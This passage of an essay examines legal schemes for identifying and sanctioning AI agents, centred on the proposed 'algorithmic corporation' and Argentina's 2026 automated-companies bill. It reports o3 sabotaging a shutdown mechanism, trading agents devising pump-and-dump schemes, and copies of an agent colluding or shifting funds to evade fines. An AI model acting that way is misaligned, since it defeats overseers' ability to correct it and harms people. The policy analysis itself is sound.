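The main objection to all these schemes is that anyone can download a model, combine it with an open scaffold and run the agent at home without an identifier. The operator of MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous by similarly simple means. People who plan to commit fraud have the most to gain from running agents without identifiers, so a compulsory identifier might cover mainly the agents whose operators are already easy to find.

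Chan and colleagues reply that a service can refuse unidentified agents, or limit how much they do, without controlling them. The limit itself matters less than how much it costs to get around it. Suppose a fraudster's agent sends 2,000 messages an hour, and a messaging service limits unidentified senders to 20 an hour. The fraudster would then need 100 accounts to send as many messages. If each account required a phone number that cost €1, the fraudster would pay only €100 more. If each required a €50 deposit, the fraudster would have to put down €5,000, and the service could keep the deposits of accounts that sent fraudulent messages.

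A service has to recognise agents to apply a limit only to them, but the commercial detector that Wang and colleagues tested mostly failed to do this. A service that cannot tell agents from humans has to slow down unidentified humans as well, or ask everyone to prove that they are human. Chan and colleagues suggest CAPTCHAs as an interim measure but expect AI systems to become better at passing them.

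Identified agents can also act for unidentified ones. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult who buys alcohol for a minor. A person could lend an agent's credential to a friend, or use an identified agent to buy something for someone the seller would have refused. The lender risks damaging their own record, which may deter someone lending to a friend more than someone who creates credentials to sell.

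Going by Arkose's data, a shop that refused every unsigned agent would turn away nearly all the legitimate ones. Even if popular products started to sign their requests, a strict rule could still force people who run their own agents to use a large AI company's hosted agent or give up the service. They may run their own to keep medical or business information away from such a company.

Even slowing these users down can seriously burden them. At 20 requests an hour, a self-hosted agent comparing 300 fares would need 15 hours, and some fares might change in that time. A service could charge a small fee for faster access, but this would favour people with more money. Chan and colleagues also warn that services may use identifiers to rank users. If a service treated people as risky because of characteristics that merely correlate with fraud, it could exclude many who had done nothing wrong.

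Some of these costs are avoidable. Let's Encrypt automatically issues free HTTPS certificates to websites, and Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents. The service could issue a key and identifier within minutes, and users wouldn't need a hosted product. But an automated check proves only that the applicant controls a key or a web address. Phishing sites routinely have valid HTTPS certificates, and fraudsters could get agent identifiers just as easily. The service could block an identifier after misconduct, but the fraudster could get another unless each one required something scarce, such as a deposit or a verified legal identity.

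For these reasons, it would be better to require identification for particular actions than for all agents. An airline could let any agent search its fares at a reasonable rate, require a payment method for a ticket, and ask for a verified delegation only for large or unusual purchases. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend limited experiments in which agents without identifiers keep some access. Most self-hosted agents would remain usable, but mass calls and large transfers would be harder to make anonymously.

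Demanding an identifier before granting access would not help against an agent that never asks for it, such as one that breaks into a server through a software flaw. To identify that agent, the server's owner has to rely on network logs, the attacker's mistakes and records that other companies happened to keep.

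## Treating the agent itself as a unit that law can sanction

Even if network logs and other companies' records trace a break-in to the person whose agent carried it out, that person may have picked a reputable product, given it a harmless task and had no reason to expect what it did. A court might still make them pay, but the threat of paying could not have prevented a harm they could not foresee. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should therefore also act on agents directly, by putting the resources they need at risk.

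### From thin to thick identity

The argument starts from thin identity, the link between an agent's action and a human principal. Arbel and colleagues consider it necessary because it lets courts pursue people who use agents maliciously or carelessly. But it achieves little if the principal is abroad, dead or penniless. Even a careful principal with plenty of money cannot foresee everything an agent will do, and checking every step would take up most of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

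They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart should pay if a manager ordered the killing or if the company could easily have screened the employee out. In most cases, though, only the employee knows the plan, and the employee can prevent the killing simply by not carrying it out. If the law punished only Walmart, the employee would have no reason to stop.

An agent's goals come from a mixture of training, system prompt, user instructions and memory that nobody fully controls or observes. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI trading agents developed pump-and-dump schemes (pushing up a price to sell at the top) without being asked to.

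The next step in the argument is that agents respond to incentives. If one tool is slow or fails, an agent tries another, and a fine that reduced its resources could change its choices in the same way. The agent only has to behave as if it were pursuing goals; it need not be conscious or fear punishment. To address sceptics, Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation that shows how language models respond as legal penalties change.

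A penalty deters an agent only if it affects that agent's own goals. The law therefore needs thick identity, which distinguishes each agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals.

### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the need for thick identity. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. To change it, the law has to treat the twins as two agents and punish Betty when she misbehaves.

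Now suppose the twins have the same aims and do not mind which twin achieves them. Anna will readily confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and will give her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. The law then has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

The same can happen with copies of an AI agent. Suppose a harmful shortcut is worth €100 to an agent, courts detect half of such cases, and the fine is €300. The expected fine is 0.5 × €300 = €150, which is more than the shortcut is worth. But if the agent is one of 18 that look alike and have separate goals, and the court fines one of them at random, the agent's expected fine is €150 / 18, or about €8. If the 18 share one goal and one pool of money, the group's expected loss is the full €150 whichever agent the court fines. If they share a goal but hold their money separately, they can move it away from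 whichever agent is likely to be fined.

Instance identifiers would not reveal which of these situations a court was facing, because they distinguish conversations, not goals.

### Why agents are hard to count

Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why it is hard to tell where one agent ends and another begins. Their story of the assistant and the home internet connection illustrates several of them.

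- Swarms: the assistant's 17 copies could be separate agents or parts of one.
- Cooperation across models: the copies work with agents based on other companies' models, so counting by model could split a group with a single goal.
- Gradual replacement: an agent can receive new weights, a new system prompt and new memories, like the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaced every plank. There may be no clear point at which the old agent ended.
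- Rapid creation and destruction: some of the helpers disappeared months before the FBI arrived, while other agents may run for years.
- Copying: a copy may include only the weights, or also the system prompt and the whole conversation. If two copies carry on, it is unclear which is the original.
- Limits of observation: nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

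Arbel and colleagues set aside theories of personal identity that require a continuous body, because one conversation with a language model can move between chips in several data centres. They prefer an approach they trace to John Locke, in which beliefs and desires belong to one thinker if they work together to produce actions. For AI, they ask only whether a group of instances behaves as if it were pursuing one set of goals. This test avoids having to decide whether an AI is a person, but an outsider still has to infer the goals from behaviour.

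### Candidates for the unit

Arbel and colleagues refer readers to the philosopher David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) on whether to count models, instances or shared goals. *The Pando Problem* sets out several candidates for what counts as an individual AI. Its title refers to a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that grow from one root system. Felling one tree leaves the others standing, but biologists can also count the whole grove as one organism.

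The table lists the essay's candidates and the difficulty a court would have in applying a sanction to each.

| Unit | Reason to choose it | How a sanction could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Its context shapes the AI's behaviour | The conversation may end before a court acts, while others pursue the same aim |
| One model | All its conversations use the same weights | Withdrawing the model would also stop agents that did nothing wrong |
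| A model family | A product can keep its name and character through updates | The current version may no longer have the fault |
| A character | One model can support several characters, and fine-tuning could probably recreate a character in another model | Deleting the original weights may leave the character running elsewhere |
| AI systems collectively | Similar training may lead them to act alike without communicating | An agent would bear little of the cost of its own actions |

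*The Pando Problem* warns that human ideas of individuality can lead people to overestimate how stable an AI's goals are, because its behaviour depends heavily on context. They can also lead people to underestimate how readily similar systems cooperate. To illustrate the second error, the essay suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fight. A real fight is hard because the same brain controls both hands. A company that used one instance of a model to supervise another could have a similar problem.

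A reader commenting on the essay points out that an agent built from several parts does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The parts may use different models, but they leave notes and instructions for one another, so the whole looks more like an organisation.

Experiments so far only hint at which unit matters to a model's behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. However, the added text also made the shutdown sound permanent and drew attention to the model's survival, so the existence of other copies may not explain the difference.

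### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require courts to settle which instances form one agent. They call it the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it could make contracts, sue and be sued. It has four main elements:

- Disclosed owners: the founders must name the human owners, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is on the public record.
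- Its own assets: the A-corp holds the money and computing resources that its agents use, so a court can seize them.
- A digital key: every legal act must carry a signature that identifies the A-corp. Without one, the A-corp has legally done nothing.
- A registry: this lists the owners and the public keys, so that a bank or shop can check a signature almost instantly.

Suppose the booking agency ran its flight sales through an A-corp. The AI in charge would hold the main key and give its sub-agents narrower permissions, as with delegation tokens. The registry could publish these limits so the airline's software could check an order against them. If the A-corp bought the wrong ticket, the traveller could sue it without identifying which model or instance made the mistake. The A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent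 as a separate actor.

Taken literally, this rule would also bind an A-corp to orders a thief gave with its stolen key. The A-corp would have a strong reason to protect its key, but it could no longer argue, as it could under UETA, that the thief's order was not its own act.

An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded it, mixed its funds with their own or told it to break the law. Arbel and colleagues favour this limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register, but they would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

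Limited liability weakens deterrence, because an A-corp cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an A-corp with €20,000 can earn €5,000 from a plan that has a 1% chance of causing €1 million in damage. The expected damage is €10,000, twice the gain. But the A-corp's expected loss is only 1% of €20,000, or €200, so the plan looks profitable to it. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would reduce this problem.

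Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a deceptive agent may present false credentials. Money launderers prefer anonymity, and some honest businesses would rather not ask. They therefore argue that the law should eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check agents' credentials. A milder version would start with risky fields such as finance and healthcare. A-corps have some precedent, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software, usually on a blockchain. An A-corp would not need a blockchain, and its owners could not be anonymous.

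The proposal is less clear about privacy. Ownership records would be public, but a shop might not need to learn who is behind an agent, just as it can accept a credit card without seeing the bank's records. These aims are compatible only if the registry limits who can look up an owner.

Like other identifiers, an A-corp's key would not help the victim of an agent that breaks in without presenting one. Arbel and colleagues expect that unregistered agents would struggle to buy computing time, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue, but that preference would not affect an agent running on its owner's computer.

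### Whether scarce resources would create coherent agents

An A-corp provides thick identity only if the AI systems inside it come to act as one agent. Arbel and colleagues expect this to happen, based on what they call the resource constraint thesis. Every goal requires resources, above all computing power, without which an agent cannot run. An AI that holds an A-corp's key therefore puts its own goals at risk whenever it shares control.

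In the paper's example, one Claude instance has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the A-corp's key, it might let the other compare prices for a car to the airport but not book a flight. It could extend those permissions later if it became confident that their goals were compatible. A keyholder that misjudged their compatibility could lose the A-corp's money to a rival's projects or to court-awarded damages. Over time, badly organised A-corps would run out of money, and the survivors would tend to be those with coherent goals.

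The case for this rests mainly on economic theory and a comparison with ordinary companies, which also restrict what new employees may do and can go bankrupt if managers run them badly. The online simulation tests only whether models respond to legal incentives, not whether agents that share a budget become more coherent. Arbel and colleagues cite research suggesting that models have some access to their own internal states. They concede that an AI may not know its own goals and may find another model's goals even harder to judge, so they also rely on competition.

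The mechanism may not work reliably. An agent whose only goal is to book one flight has no use for money after the purchase, so a fine two years later would not interfere with its goal. Owners can also weaken the constraint by putting more money into a badly run A-corp or emptying a successful one. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners might do the latter if the AI's goals differed from their own.

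The twins' problem could also recur between A-corps. Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can govern agents that care about their copies, as long as those copies are in the same A-corp. But thousands of unrelated owners would probably use the same few models. If instances of one model shared goals across many A-corps, seizing one A-corp's assets might do little to deter them.

Even a coherent A-corp might not obey the law. Companies that keep their resources tend to survive competition, so an A-corp that commits fraud and is rarely caught could outlast an honest one. Researchers could test part of the thesis by giving groups of agents a shared budget and varying who controls it and whether fines reduce it. They could then measure whether the agents' choices become more consistent and more lawful over many rounds.

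An A-corp could also behave well only until it had enough money and power to defy the law. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can see and confiscate its assets, that a legal way to gain resources makes breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in protecting the legal order. These incentives would have little effect on an agent that expected one decisive act to put it beyond the courts' reach. If A-corps instead came to control much of the economy legally, governments could tax them or limit their size until they had a good track record.

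### Keeping responsibility with people and firms

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Arbel and colleagues, LoPucki favoured banning algorithms from running businesses because such businesses would be useful mainly for crime. LoPucki also feared that they would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues respond that large countries could require registration for access to their markets and to computing power. This might work for agents that need data centres or want to sell to the public, but a criminal group that needed neither could still register in a lenient country.

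Maarten Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) considers how to allocate liability among the people behind an agent. It argues that agents' limited abilities and constant need for human consultation weaken the case for treating them as "e-persons". Arbel and colleagues call this observation dated, citing METR measurements that show the length of tasks agents can complete doubling about every seven months. But greater ability is not by itself a reason to make the agent liable. It makes close human supervision less practical, and it may also strengthen the case for making the companies that profit from agents pay for the harm.

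In Arbel and colleagues' summary, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl's *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) argues instead that existing technical and commercial systems already limit what agents can do, and that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy the agents. For example, a card company can block a suspicious payment whatever the agent's goals are.

A weakness in the Walmart comparison is that companies can control an agent in ways that an employer cannot control an employee. A developer can retrain the model, and a deployer can restrict its permissions, for instance by making it impossible to spend more than €400. So a company may have been able to make a harm less likely even if no user could have foreseen it. Strict liability would give companies a reason to look for such measures without requiring courts to identify the agent's goals. The case for sanctioning the agent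 itself is strongest for the harm that remains after companies have taken every precaution worth its cost, and nobody yet knows how much that is. Gervais and Nay would likewise leave liability with the principal.

### Legal duties without personhood

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them property or other rights. The aim is for agents to refuse to break the law for their principals. At present, an agent cannot strictly break the law, because the law imposes duties only on persons. Instead of imposing duties on agents, the law could have courts ask whether a human who did the same thing would have acted illegally. O'Keefe calls this the "fictive approach" and accepts that it would be easier to introduce, but prefers actual duties.

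Agents may do things no human can, such as copying themselves, talking to hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memories. A judge would struggle to say whether a human who did the same would have acted lawfully. Comparing an agent to a human also fails for laws that apply only to AI, because a human cannot break them.

Real duties would also make vicarious liability easier to apply, because it depends on a wrong by the employee or agent. An agent with no duties cannot commit a wrong, so a court would have to rely on a fiction to hold the principal liable. If the agent had duties, the victim could prove that it had breached them and then claim from its principal, even if the principal had been careful. This would compensate victims for some of the harms that concern Arbel and colleagues without giving the agent any assets. It would not give the agent a separate incentive, though,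 so the developer would have to train it to follow the law.

The counting problem remains under O'Keefe's approach, since courts may need rules for when several instances of the same or similar models count as one actor. For example, one instance might learn that an invoice is fraudulent while another, unaware of this, pays it. Whether "the agent" knowingly took part in fraud would depend on whether the law treated the two instances as one actor. O'Keefe takes no position on legal personhood, noting that lawmakers could add rights later but would not have to.

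### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would allow AI-run "automated companies". Article 14 would require such a company to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name. The company would also have to pay from its own assets for harm its agents caused. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib summarise their A-corp proposal, supports the idea of automated companies but criticises the bill. The bill lacked the registry, digital keys and ownership disclosure that an A-corp would have, so a victim might not be able to find out which company's agent was responsible.

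The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post replies that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would make them easier to control.

The post describes the proposed companies as run entirely by AI agents, but the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). A victim who knew which company to sue would therefore also have a person to sue.

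Deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger told the Senate in June that there was no reason to expect non-human companies to be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The committee debate restarted in August despite criticism of the bill (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

Later that month, the government agreed to change the bill, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said the body managing an automated company would have to include at least one legal person capable of controlling the automated systems. This would rule out a company with nobody responsible for it. But that legal person could itself be a company, so a victim might have to trace a second set of owners to reach a human.

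The proposal was still a bill on 27 September, when ABC Color published *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a report by the news agency EFE. Experts told EFE that the plan was a leap into the void with no precedent anywhere in the world.
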